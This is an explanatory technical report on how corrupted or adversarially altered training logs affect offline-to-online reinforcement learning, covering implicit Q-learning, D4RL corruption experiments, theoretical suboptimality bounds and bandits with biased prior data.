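# Corrupted data in offline-to-online reinforcement learning: what fine-tuning inherits and what it sheds

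## Offline pretraining, online fine-tuning and the kinds of corruption

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system in two phases. In the first phase, offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), an algorithm learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed dataset of recorded experience. In the second phase, online fine-tuning, the system acts on that policy and continues learning from the new experience it records. The approach suits fields such as robotics and logistics, where old logs exist and running an untrained policy would be costly or dangerous.

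In this report, data corruption is any difference between a record and what happened, whether accidental or deliberate. Sensors drift, annotators mislabel, and an attacker may alter log entries. Whether new experience from online fine-tuning removes the effects of these errors depends on where the errors have ended up by the time fine-tuning starts, and on whether the new records are any cleaner than the old ones.

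### A walking robot and its logs

Suppose a two-legged robot has to walk forward without falling. Many times a second, its controller reads the state *s* (joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the torso) and sends an action *a* (a torque for each motor). The robot then receives a reward *r*, a number that grows with forward progress, and enters the next state *s′*. The record (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) is called a transition.

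The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(*s′*|*s*,*a*) that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

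A policy π(*a*|*s*) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ Two functions measure how well a policy is doing. V(*s*) is the return to expect from state *s* onward. Q(*s*,*a*) is the return to expect after taking action *a* in *s* and following the policy from then on. One equation links them:

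$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Because of this link, an algorithm can learn from a step before the walk ends. It adds the reward of that step to its current estimate of V at the next state, and uses the sum as a target for Q. This is called bootstrapping, and it is also how an error in one estimate spreads to others. The learned value function is called the critic.

Algorithms in this family store transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. In ordinary online training, the robot keeps adding transitions to the buffer, whereas in offline RL the buffer is the dataset, with no new transitions added.

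Online fine-tuning adds very little to the offline procedure. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) first trained on a fixed dataset of accurate logs, using a million updates for most tasks. They then let the agent act, added each new transition to the replay buffer, and made one update per environment step, keeping all other training details the same. On six simulated maze tasks, each with a nominal maximum score of 100, the total score rose from 370.1 to 473.7 after a million online steps.

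### The D4RL benchmark and its scores

Much of the experimental work on corrupted logs starts from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for offline RL. Each task pairs a fixed training dataset with a simulator for testing the trained policy. Three of the tasks resemble the walking robot: Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a flat running figure. In AntMaze, a harder group of tasks, a four-legged robot moves through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal.

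The locomotion datasets come in several qualities. For the "medium-replay" version, Fu and colleagues trained the online algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) from scratch, stopped when it reached a middling level of performance, and kept every transition in its replay buffer. The dataset therefore mixes poor behaviour from early in training with more competent behaviour from later. In the original release it had 200,920 transitions for Hopper, 101,000 for HalfCheetah and 100,930 for Walker2d, compared with a million in each "medium" dataset, which came from a single partially trained policy. Researchers studying corruption favour medium-replay because its mixture is more like the logs of a real project.

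Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the average return, over 100 episodes, of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. For the locomotion tasks, a score of 100 corresponds to the return of a trained SAC agent, which was 4592.3 on Walker2d, 3234.3 on Hopper and 12135.0 on HalfCheetah. One point is therefore about 46 units of raw return on Walker2d and about 124 on HalfCheetah. Some scores fall below 0 or above 100.

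The D4RL benchmark is still available. *Minari* (2026) describes a public repository of RL datasets that includes 31 D4RL datasets and the script that generated each one, so anyone can produce a variant.

D4RL's records are accurate, so researchers who study corruption have to add it themselves. They know exactly which records are false and can run the final test in a clean simulator. But the added corruption is less realistic, because the usual procedure alters each chosen record independently, whereas a bent joint sensor errs in the same direction for weeks.

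### Why offline training needs pessimism

The older method, Q-learning, trains the critic by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

where D is the dataset and $Q_{\hat\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The maximum ranges over every possible action, including torques that no record contains. For those the neural network can only extrapolate. Suppose five untried torques are all truly worth 50 and the critic puts them at 42, 47, 50, 55 and 61. Its average guess is nearly right, but the maximum picks out 61, and 61 goes into the target for the step before. An online learner would try that torque, stumble, and correct the estimate. An offline learner has no such opportunity, and the overestimates feed on one another.

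Fu and colleagues measured the damage by running SAC on fixed datasets without letting it collect new data. On the medium data, it scored 0.8 on Hopper and −4.3 on HalfCheetah. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards, scored 29.0 and 36.1 on the same data.

Offline methods build in pessimism, also called conservatism. Some keep the policy close to the actions in the dataset, while others train the critic to give low values to actions that are rare or absent in the dataset. In both cases, more pessimism reduces the policy's exposure to bad value estimates but leaves it less room to improve.

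Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* that a method that keeps the policy close to the data also keeps it close to the corrupted records. During online fine-tuning, the same constraint can discourage the agent from trying actions that would expose the errors.

### Implicit Q-learning and its three losses

Most of the corruption-robust methods in this area build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, including RIQL, a variant by Yang and colleagues. IQL achieves its pessimism by evaluating the critic only on actions in the dataset. It has three parts, each with its own loss.

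The value loss fits V to the better recorded actions in each state:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[L_2^\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\right], \qquad L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

This is a squared error with weight τ when Q exceeds V and 1 − τ when Q is below V. The V that minimises the loss is the τ-expectile, which is like a mean but gives more weight to high values when τ is above 0.5. If the log holds three torques for about the same posture, worth 10, 20 and 60, then τ = 0.5 gives the ordinary mean of 30. V rises to about 39 at τ = 0.7, the setting for locomotion, and to about 52 at τ = 0.9, the setting for AntMaze. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 60, the best value in the log. The critic therefore approximates the maximum in Q-learning without evaluating any torque that isn't in the log.

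The Q loss is an ordinary squared error against the bootstrapped target:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

The symmetric squared error averages over luck in the outcome, so the expectile selects only among actions. If Kostrikov and colleagues had applied the asymmetric error directly to these targets, a poor action that happened to end well would have passed for a good one. However, the squared error's effect on the critic grows with the size of the error, so one extreme target can outweigh many small errors.

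The policy loss is weighted imitation:

$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The advantage, Q − V, measures how much a recorded action's value exceeds the state's value. The policy learns to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. With β = 3, the setting for locomotion tasks, advantages of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 give weights of about 4.5, 1 and 0.2. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100. At β = 0, the formula reduces to behavioural cloning.

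*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, draws the general lesson that an offline method can improve on its data without maximising over actions the data do not support.

In these formulas, reward and next state appear only in the Q loss, so an error in either can affect the policy only through the critic. State and action appear in all three losses, so a false action can distort the critic, and the policy may also copy it directly.

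### Corrupting a transition

The corruption rate *c* is the share of transitions that the experimenter alters, and the corruption scale ε sets the size of the alterations, usually in standard deviations of the altered field. Yang and colleagues used *c* = 0.3 and ε = 1 for their main results, and later studies have largely adopted their definitions.

In their random corruption of states, each selected record receives

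$$\hat{s} = s + \lambda\cdot \mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon, \epsilon]^{d}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in the state and each entry gets its own draw. At ε = 1, then, every entry moves by at most one standard deviation and by half of one on average. Actions and next states follow the same formula with their own standard deviations. Rewards are the exception. Yang and colleagues discard the true reward and draw a new one from the range −30ε to 30ε, because they had noticed that offline RL tends to shrug off small random errors in reward.

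An invented example makes the four cases concrete. Reduce the robot's state to two entries, torso tilt in radians and forward speed in metres per second, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.80. Let the action be a single knee torque with a standard deviation of 0.50. With ε = 1, one draw for each field might give these records:

| Version | State (tilt, speed) | Action | Reward | Next state (tilt, speed) |
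|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10, 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.12, 1.30 |
| State corrupted | **0.28, 0.80** | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.12, 1.30 |
| Action corrupted | 0.10, 1.20 | **0.00** | 1.5 | 0.12, 1.30 |
| Reward corrupted | 0.10, 1.20 | 0.40 | **−21.4** | 0.12, 1.30 |
| Next state corrupted | 0.10, 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.5 | **−0.02, 1.78** |

Researchers call the last case dynamics corruption because the effect of an action is now recorded incorrectly, although the robot's physics has not changed. In a clean log, each record's next state matches the state in the following record. The experimenters alter these two copies independently, so they may no longer match in a corrupted log.

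The effect on the critic depends on which field of the transition is corrupted. Suppose γ is 0.99, the true reward is 1.5, and the critic assigns the true next state a value of 100. The clean target for Q is then 1.5 + 99 = 100.5. A false reward of −21.4 lowers it to 77.6. The effect of a false next state depends on the value the critic assigns to that state. If the value is 40, the target drops to 41.1. A small error in the recorded posture can therefore do more harm than a large error in a single reward, if it changes the posture from balanced to falling.

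Adversarial corruption stays within the same bounds but is chosen to do the most harm. Yang and colleagues first trained a separate agent on the clean data. For each selected record, they then used 100 small steps of gradient descent to search the permitted range for the alteration to which that agent's critic gave the lowest value. An attack on the state replaces the recorded posture with one in which the recorded torque is a bad choice, and an attack on the action replaces the torque with a bad one. In both cases the record still shows the good outcome. An attack on the next state makes a sound step look like the start of a fall. For rewards, they needed no search and multiplied the true reward by −ε, which turns 1.5 into −1.5. The altered reward is well inside the normal range, so a filter that looks for extreme values would miss it.

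Studies also combine the four kinds of corruption. The mixed attack of Yang and colleagues selects records to corrupt independently for each field, so at a rate of 0.2 per field, about 59% of transitions have at least one false entry. This matters when comparing rates across experiments.

### False records, real disturbances and test-time attacks

The term "robustness to noise or attack" covers three situations, and applying evidence about one to another requires an argument.

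In the first kind of corruption, the agent interacts with the environment normally, but the data is recorded incorrectly. For example, a robot reads its true tilt and steps well, but a fault in the logging software writes the wrong number to disk. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adopts this model for fine-tuning, with corruption occurring as the transition enters the buffer.

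In the second, the robot is physically disturbed while it trains, as when a motor weakens or a gust pushes the torso sideways. If the log records the true states and rewards, it is not corrupted in the sense defined above. A log from a robot with a weak motor is accurate, and may become misleading only once an engineer has repaired the motor.

In the third situation, training is undisturbed and the interference begins only when the trained policy is deployed. A large literature on robust RL deals with this case. Yang and colleagues and He and colleagues instead train on corrupted data and test in a clean environment.

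A real fault can cause more than one kind of corruption. If a miscalibrated tilt sensor feeds both the controller and the log, the robot acts on a false reading and the log records that reading as correct.

Poor behaviour differs from corrupted records because the data can still be accurate. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a toy maze dataset as "heavily corrupted by suboptimal actions" because it held 99 random trajectories and one optimal one, though every record was true. The clumsy early walks in a medium-replay log are also accurate data, and a critic can learn from them what to avoid.

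### Where pretraining corruption can survive

Errors from the offline dataset can carry over into fine-tuning through the policy's weights, the critic's weights, any old data the designer keeps, and the statistics used to normalise the inputs. He and colleagues' algorithm uses all four. It keeps the pretrained policy frozen beside a new one, transfers the critic, continues to sample from the corrupted dataset, and normalises states with that dataset's mean and standard deviation.

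Policy weights determine how the robot acts when it first goes online, and so which experience it gathers. Further training on those weights can overwrite a bad behaviour, but if the designer freezes them, the behaviour remains available for as long as the policy does. Fine-tuning may also leave a backdoor intact, because ordinary practice may never trigger it. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants to appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

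Errors in the critic spread by bootstrapping. If the critic undervalues one posture by 40, the target for the step leading to it is too low by 39.6, the target for the step before that by 39.2, and the target for a step a hundred moves before the posture by about 15, unless other data change the estimates. New experience corrects the estimates for postures the robot visits, but a critic that undervalues a posture also steers the robot away from it.

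Retained data have a more mechanical effect, whose size depends on the sampling rule. A log of 100,000 transitions with 30% corrupted contains 30,000 false records. If new transitions join the same buffer and the algorithm samples it uniformly, those records make up less than 3% of samples after a million online steps. He et al. instead draw half of each batch from the old dataset. If 30% of that dataset is corrupted, old false records make up about 15% of every batch throughout training. Designers retain old data for stability, and a separate literature covers that choice.

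Normalisation statistics are the easiest of the four to overlook. Before training, the algorithm subtracts a mean from every entry of the state and divides by a standard deviation. Yang and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, compute both from all states and next states in the corrupted dataset. The policy is trained on inputs at that scale, so online fine-tuning has to keep using it. The standard random corruption should do little harm, because noise with a mean of zero on 30% of the states widens the pooled standard deviation by only about 2.5%. But a sensor that reads one standard deviation too high in 30% of all entries would move the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, and each correct reading online would then be shifted after normalisation.

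Fine-tuning can inherit the effects of corrupted rewards in a similar way. For locomotion, Kostrikov and colleagues divide all rewards by the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset. Random rewards between −30 and 30 on 30% of the steps add a spread of roughly 300 units to the return of a 1,000-step walk, which tends to widen that gap. Dividing by a larger number shrinks the advantages and the difference in weight between good and bad actions, so the policy loss moves closer to plain imitation.

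Corruption of the online data is a separate source of error, with its own rate and scale. In their main experiments, He and colleagues set the online rate at 0.5 and the offline rate at 0.3. Half of each batch comes from online data, so about 25% of the batch is corrupted online data and another 15% is corrupted offline data, for a total of about 40%. A low final score could result from corruption in the offline data, the online data or both. To measure what fine-tuning inherits, an experimenter has to corrupt only the offline data and compare the result with a run in which both datasets are clean.

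## What theorems say about learning from corrupted data

Theorists study corrupted data by taking a simplified task, letting an adversary alter part of the dataset, and working out how far even the best algorithm must fall short of the optimal policy. Most of their results concern only offline training, but they matter for fine-tuning because they give a lower bound on the damage that pretraining can pass on and identify errors that no amount of offline data can correct.

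### The loss that no offline algorithm can avoid

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied linear MDPs, in which a known function φ(*s*,*a*) describes each state-action pair by *d* numbers, called features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. A lookup table is the special case in which every pair has its own feature, so *d* equals the number of pairs. Episodes last *H* steps, and rewards are not discounted. The adversary inspects *N* clean transitions and replaces up to ε*N* of them with anything. In these theorems ε is the share of records altered, which the experimenters write as *c*. The suboptimality gap is the expected return of the optimal policy minus that of the learned one.

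Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any method of data collection and any algorithm, some task and some attack produce a gap of order *dHε*. The proof idea uses a lookup table with *S* states and *A* actions, where at least one state-action pair accounts for no more than 1/*SA* of the data. An adversary who uses the whole corruption budget on that pair can shift its average reward by *SA*ε. Suppose a rival pair has a reward halfway between the true value and the shifted one. The data are then equally consistent with honest records, in which case the rare pair is better than its rival, and with false records, in which case it is worse. An algorithm that accepts either explanation loses at least *SAHε*/2 if the other is correct.

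With 20 pairs and 1% false records, for example, the rarest pair makes up at most 5% of the data. The adversary can falsify a fifth of that pair's records and shift a reward that lies between 0 and 1 by 0.2. With 100 pairs, the same 1% can be enough to falsify every record of the rarest pair. Once *d* reaches 1/ε, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible.

A larger dataset does not help, because the adversary can corrupt more data as the dataset grows. The attack works even if the adversary alters only rewards and plans everything from how the data were collected, without seeing any records.

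Robust estimation of a single mean does not have this problem with dimension. A reinforcement learning dataset involves many small estimation problems, and the adversary can concentrate its corruption on one of them. For example, the log of a competent walking robot contains few records of the postures just before a fall, so a few false records there can greatly change the estimates for those postures.

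### Coverage and an unknown corruption rate

How close an algorithm can come to this floor depends on what the data cover. Zhang and colleagues analysed a robust form of least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of the episode and fits Q at each step by regression. They assume a regression method that tolerates outliers. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data, which in a lookup table is simply the share of the rarest pair. If ξ is above zero, the gap is at most of order

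$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^2H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2 N}} + \frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\varepsilon$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. More data shrinks the left-hand term and leaves the right-hand one as it is. Because ξ cannot exceed 1/*d*, the corruption term is at best of order *H*³*d*ε, which matches the lower bound apart from factors of *H*. The designer need not know ε, provided that the regression method doesn't require it.

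Real logs rarely cover every action in every state. A weaker condition is that they cover one good policy. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage with the relative condition number κ. In the tabular setting, κ is the largest ratio between how often the good policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. If a good gait spends 10% of its time in a posture that makes up 1% of the log, κ is at least 10.

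Under this condition the algorithm needs pessimism, so it subtracts a penalty from Q wherever data are sparse. The corruption term is then of order *H*²*d*√(κε). The square root weakens the bound when the corruption rate is small, because √ε is much larger than ε (0.1 when ε = 0.01). The square root comes from the penalty, which in a lookup table is proportional to √(ε/ν) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν of the data. An earlier penalty from online theory grows as ε/ν instead. At ε = 0.01, the earlier penalty is smaller for a pair with 5% of the data (0.2 against 0.45) but far larger for a pair with 0.01% (100 against 10). Zhang and colleagues' simulation suggests that both penalties could be tighter.

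To set this penalty, the designer has to know ε or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement is not specific to their method, using a two-armed bandit, a task with no states in which each of two actions ("arms") pays a random reward. With example numbers filled in, their construction starts from a log of 1,000 pulls. Arm 1 has 200 pulls and an average reward of 0.75, while arm 2 has 800 and an average of 0.5. The same log would result if no data were corrupted or if arm 1's rewards really averaged 0.25 and an adversary changed 100 of them from 0 to 1.

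Any algorithm that finds the best arm whenever its data are clean must choose arm 1, and it loses 0.25 per pull if the log is corrupted. An algorithm designed to guard against 10% corruption can choose arm 2 instead, but it then loses 0.25 per pull if the log is clean. If arm 1 had made up only 10% of the log, the adversary could have falsified all of arm 1's records, and the loss could have reached 0.5 per pull.

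Online learning avoids this problem because the learner chooses what to sample. Suppose it pulls each arm 500 times. If an adversary keeps falsifying 10% of the new records, the difference between the two averages moves by at most 0.2, which is too little to hide a true difference of 0.25. If the new records are clean, the only error is sampling noise.

But the online guarantees that Zhang and colleagues cite also have conditions. The natural policy gradient algorithm reaches a gap of order √(κε) without needing ε as an input, but someone must supply an exploration policy that already visits the relevant states. Without such a policy, the best result they knew of tolerated a corruption rate of order 1/√*T* over *T* episodes, or about 0.1% for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

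### Cumulative corruption and uncertainty weights

A corruption rate measures the share of records that are altered, regardless of how wrong each one is. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measured the total amount of corruption instead. For each record, they compared the expected reward plus the value of the next state under the true task with the same quantity under the corrupted one. The cumulative corruption ζ is the sum of the absolute differences over all *n* episodes and *H* steps. Ten thousand records that are each off by 0.001 count the same as ten that are each off by 1. A fixed share ε of altered records is the special case ζ = ε*nH*.

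Their adversary also acts earlier, altering the reward and the next state before the data collector sees them, so one alteration changes the rest of the episode. This is closer to a faulty sensor that feeds the robot's controller than to a fault that corrupts the log afterwards.

Ordinary least squares copes badly with such data. The error in the fitted values, summed over the dataset, has a radius of order √(ζ + ln 𝒩), where 𝒩 measures how rich the class of candidate value functions is. The radius therefore grows without limit whenever ζ grows with the dataset. Ye and colleagues divide each record's squared error by a weight:

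$$\sigma_i^2 = \max\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the state-action pair of record *i*, α and λ are constants, and *f* and *f′* range over the candidate value functions. The fraction compares how much two candidates can disagree at this record with how much they disagree over the whole dataset. It is large when few other records give information about the same pair, and an adversary would choose to corrupt those isolated records. Since each weight depends on all the others, the algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and recomputes them until no σ² more than doubles in a round.

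In a lookup table with α = 0.1, ignoring λ, a state-action pair with at least 100 records keeps its full weight, while each record of a pair with 25 records gets a quarter of the full weight. All records of a pair are down-weighted equally, so the pair's average reward does not change, but its pessimism penalty rises. When pairs share features, the weights also limit how much a suspect record can change the estimates for neighbouring pairs.

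With these weights the radius drops to order αζ + √(ln 𝒩). For a linear MDP, the suboptimality gap is then of order

$$\frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{d\,\zeta}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for the corruption term. If ζ grows no faster than √*n*, corruption leaves the rate of learning unchanged, and if it grows more slowly than *n*, its effect eventually disappears. At a fixed corruption rate the term settles at a constant proportional to ε, which is better than the √ε of Zhang and colleagues under partial coverage. But the linear form assumes data that explore every feature direction about as evenly as possible.

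The theorem also assumes that ζ is known, and Ye and colleagues leave unknown corruption as an open problem. In their experiments, they tuned α and replaced the supremum, which is impractical to compute for neural networks, with the disagreement among ten critics. Over twelve combinations of three D4RL locomotion tasks and four attacks on rewards or next states, the weighted method averaged a raw return of 2,212.8, compared with 1,083.6 for the same method with equal weights. The weights did not restore clean performance, and on HalfCheetah with adversarial rewards they raised the return from 243.1 to 1,016.7, less than a tenth of the expert's.

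### More features than records

All these bounds grow with *d*, and a modern network can easily have more features than there are records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) treats the case where *d* exceeds *N* but only *s* of the features affect rewards and transitions. The learner doesn't know which features these are, and the adversary may rewrite whole trajectories, up to a share ε of them.

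They found that the usual form of pessimism fails here, even on clean data. Value iteration estimates Q-values and then picks the action with the highest estimate, so an overestimate at any state-action pair can lead the policy to choose that action. A safe penalty therefore has to cover every pair separately. When the relevant features are unknown, it must also allow for the worst choice of 2*s* features at each pair, which makes the penalties so large that the bound is useless.

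Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method that only has to be pessimistic about the current policy's value at the starting state. It holds the policy fixed and searches for the lowest such value consistent with the data.

If there are enough data and they cover one good policy, the gap is of order *H*³√(κ*s*ε), up to logarithms. This result relies on a regression method that searches over subsets of features and is too slow to use in practice. With a faster regression method, the dependence on the corruption rate worsens to ε^(1/4). Even then, the critic's optimisation limits how many features may have non-zero weight, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for that step.

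Replacing *d* by *s* improves the bound for problems with this structure, but the coverage term κ can still grow with *d*. If every state-action pair has its own feature and the log covers the pairs evenly, κ can be as large as *d*.

### Implicit Q-learning at a fixed corruption rate

None of the algorithms above is the one that most experimenters fine-tune. For IQL, Yang and colleagues proved a separate bound. It compares the policy that IQL learns from corrupted data, $\tilde\pi$, with the policy it learns from clean data, π:

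$$V^{\pi}-V^{\tilde\pi} \le \frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\right) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and *M* is a coverage coefficient of at least 1. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are the ordinary errors of imitation on clean and on corrupted data, which typically shrink as *N* grows. The corruption total ζ sums two quantities over the records. The first measures how far the false reward and next state shift the target for Q, much as in the definition of Ye and colleagues. The second is the logarithm of how far corruption changes the probabilities of actions in a state, so even a large distortion of the actions adds only moderately to ζ.

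The square root comes from the proof's use of Pinsker's inequality. The loss in value is at most a constant times the average distance between the action probabilities of the two policies that IQL is trained to imitate. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Averaged over the records, the divergence is at most of order ζ/*N*.

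Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust under what they call a "mild assumption", that ζ grows more slowly than *N*. This assumption fits a dataset that has a fixed number of old errors and grows by adding clean records, but not their experiments, which corrupt 30% of the records whatever the size of the dataset. At a fixed corruption rate, ζ/*N* stays constant, and so does the corruption term. When they compare their bound with that of Zhang and colleagues, they take ζ to be at most ε*N*, which gives a term of order √ε.

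The bound's constants are also a problem. With γ = 0.99, the setting in the experiments, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If *M* = 1 and ζ/*N* = 0.3, the corruption term is about 11,000 times $R_{\max}$. Two policies can differ in value by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when ζ/*N* falls below 0.0001, which is equivalent to ten fully corrupted records in a dataset of 100,000.

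The problem is worse for dynamics corruption, because the definition measures it by the largest shift over all possible value functions. In a deterministic simulator, any change to the next state, however small, therefore counts as maximal.

The proof also assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function, so it leaves out errors that build up in the critic through bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues justify this assumption in the limit of infinite data, but with heavy-tailed targets their justification relies on RIQL's modified loss. For ordinary IQL, the theorem is best read as an argument that weighted imitation does not amplify errors much once the critic is correct.

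How a fixed corruption rate enters each bound, with all other factors removed, is as follows:

| Bound | Dependence on rate | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage; Ye and colleagues | ε | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage; Yang and colleagues; Tran and colleagues, slow estimator | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Tran and colleagues, faster estimator | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

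No entry depends on the number of records, so enlarging a log without improving its quality should improve these guarantees only up to a point. The rows can't be used to predict performance, because the omitted factors differ and can be very large.

### Learning from old and new data together

Fine-tuning adds data from a different source, and theorists call learning from the mixture hybrid reinforcement learning. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) analysed the Hy-Q algorithm in *Hybrid RL*. In each round, Hy-Q acts on its current Q-value estimates, collects one new transition for each step of the episode, and refits the estimates by least squares on all old and new data. They prove that it learns efficiently if the old data cover some high-quality policy and the task has suitable structure.

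Song and colleagues describe Hy-Q as robust to low-quality offline data, by which they mean data collected by a poor policy, not data containing false records. In one experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, half of the 100,000 offline transitions came from a random policy. The theory assumes that every offline reward and next state comes from the true task. Hy-Q's regression weights all records equally, and in the analysis the offline and online datasets are the same size by the last round. If some offline records were false, their share of the combined data at the end would therefore still be half their share of the offline data.

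Keeping old data can also help less than it appears to. Song and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for lookup tables, offline data give online learning no statistical advantage in the worst case. They argue for the hybrid approach largely on computational grounds.

There is even less theory on fine-tuning after training on altered data. In September 2025, He et al. described robustness in this setting as "still unexplored", and their paper mainly contributed an algorithm and experiments. The closest theorems cover bandits whose old rewards come from a different distribution than the new ones, which can happen when the old rewards are falsified.

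Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over *T* pulls compared with always choosing the best arm. Their baseline is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which ignores old data. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. For an arm that is worse than the best by Δ, its regret is of order log *T*/Δ. If $T_S$ old pulls of that arm are known to be honest, earlier algorithms reduce this to order

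$$\max\left\{\frac{\log T}{\Delta} - T_S\,\Delta,\ 0\right\}$$

Cheung and Lyu prove that, without further information, no algorithm can both achieve this saving when the old data are right and do no worse than UCB when they are wrong. They compare two tasks with identical old data, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. The old data are right in the first task, but in the second, arm 2 has become slightly better.

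An algorithm that beats UCB in the honest task does so by seldom pulling arm 2. In the misleading task, only those pulls would reveal the error, so the algorithm cannot detect it for a long time and its regret grows faster than √*T*. The result holds even with infinitely many old pulls.

The advantage that Zhang and colleagues found in online learning therefore depends on sampling widely enough for new experience to correct the old data, but pretraining is meant to avoid that sampling.

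The missing information is a bound *V*(*a*) on how far the old mean of arm *a* can be from the new one. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two upper bounds for each arm. One uses only the arm's *N* new pulls. The other pools old and new pulls, and adds to the usual margin an allowance for bias:

$$\frac{T_S(a)}{N(a)+T_S(a)}\,V(a)$$

MIN-UCB then uses the smaller of the two bounds. When the old data are plentiful and *V* is small, the pooled bound is lower and reduces exploration. Otherwise the algorithm uses the bound from new data alone. If the designer knows nothing and sets *V* to infinity, MIN-UCB becomes plain UCB. If *V* is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The impossibility result implies that the algorithm cannot learn a suitable *V* from the online data and still beat UCB.

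A known corruption rate can supply such a bound. In the log of 1,000 pulls above, 100 false records with rewards between 0 and 1 could move arm 1's average by at most 0.5 and arm 2's by at most 0.125. So in a bandit, the designer can make sure that old rewards do no harm by either discarding them or keeping them with a valid bound on their error.

Neither is easy to apply to a pretrained robot. Deleting the log doesn't change the critic's weights, and the designer has no comparable limit on how wrong those weights are.

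### An invented example of pooling and starting afresh

Suppose arm A pays 0.6 on average and arm B pays 0.5, so the true gap is 0.1. The old data are accurate for A. For B they hold 10,000 pulls that overstate its mean by 0.3, so B appears to pay 0.8. If the learner pools old and new pulls, the remaining bias after *n* new pulls of B is

$$0.3\times\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000+n}$$

B's estimate does not fall to the level of A's until *n* = 20,000, when the bias has shrunk to 0.1. By then the learner has lost 2,000 units of reward by pulling the worse arm.

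With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a learner that discards the log can estimate a mean to within 0.05 at 95% confidence after (1.96 × 0.5/0.05)² pulls, or about 385 per arm. If both estimates are that close, it ranks the arms correctly. It loses about 39 units of reward by pulling B that many times. MIN-UCB with *V* = 0.3 for arm B would get nearly the same benefit as discarding the log. Its pooled bound starts more than 0.6 above B's true mean, because the bias and the allowance each add 0.3, so the bound from new data alone becomes smaller after roughly 50 pulls (taking the logarithm in its margin as 10).

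The sampling rule can make pooling worse. If half of every training batch always comes from the log, as in He and colleagues' algorithm, and B is equally common in both halves, B's bias settles at 0.15. This is larger than the gap, so no number of new pulls will correct the ranking.

The direction of the error also matters. If the log overstates an arm's value, the learner tends to pull that arm and collect data that corrects the estimate. Suppose the log understates the value of the better arm, A, putting it at 0.3. A learner that always takes the arm with the higher estimate will pull B indefinitely and never collect the data that would correct its estimate of A. UCB avoids this because the margin it adds to a neglected arm's estimate keeps growing, but ordinary fine-tuning often has no such mechanism.

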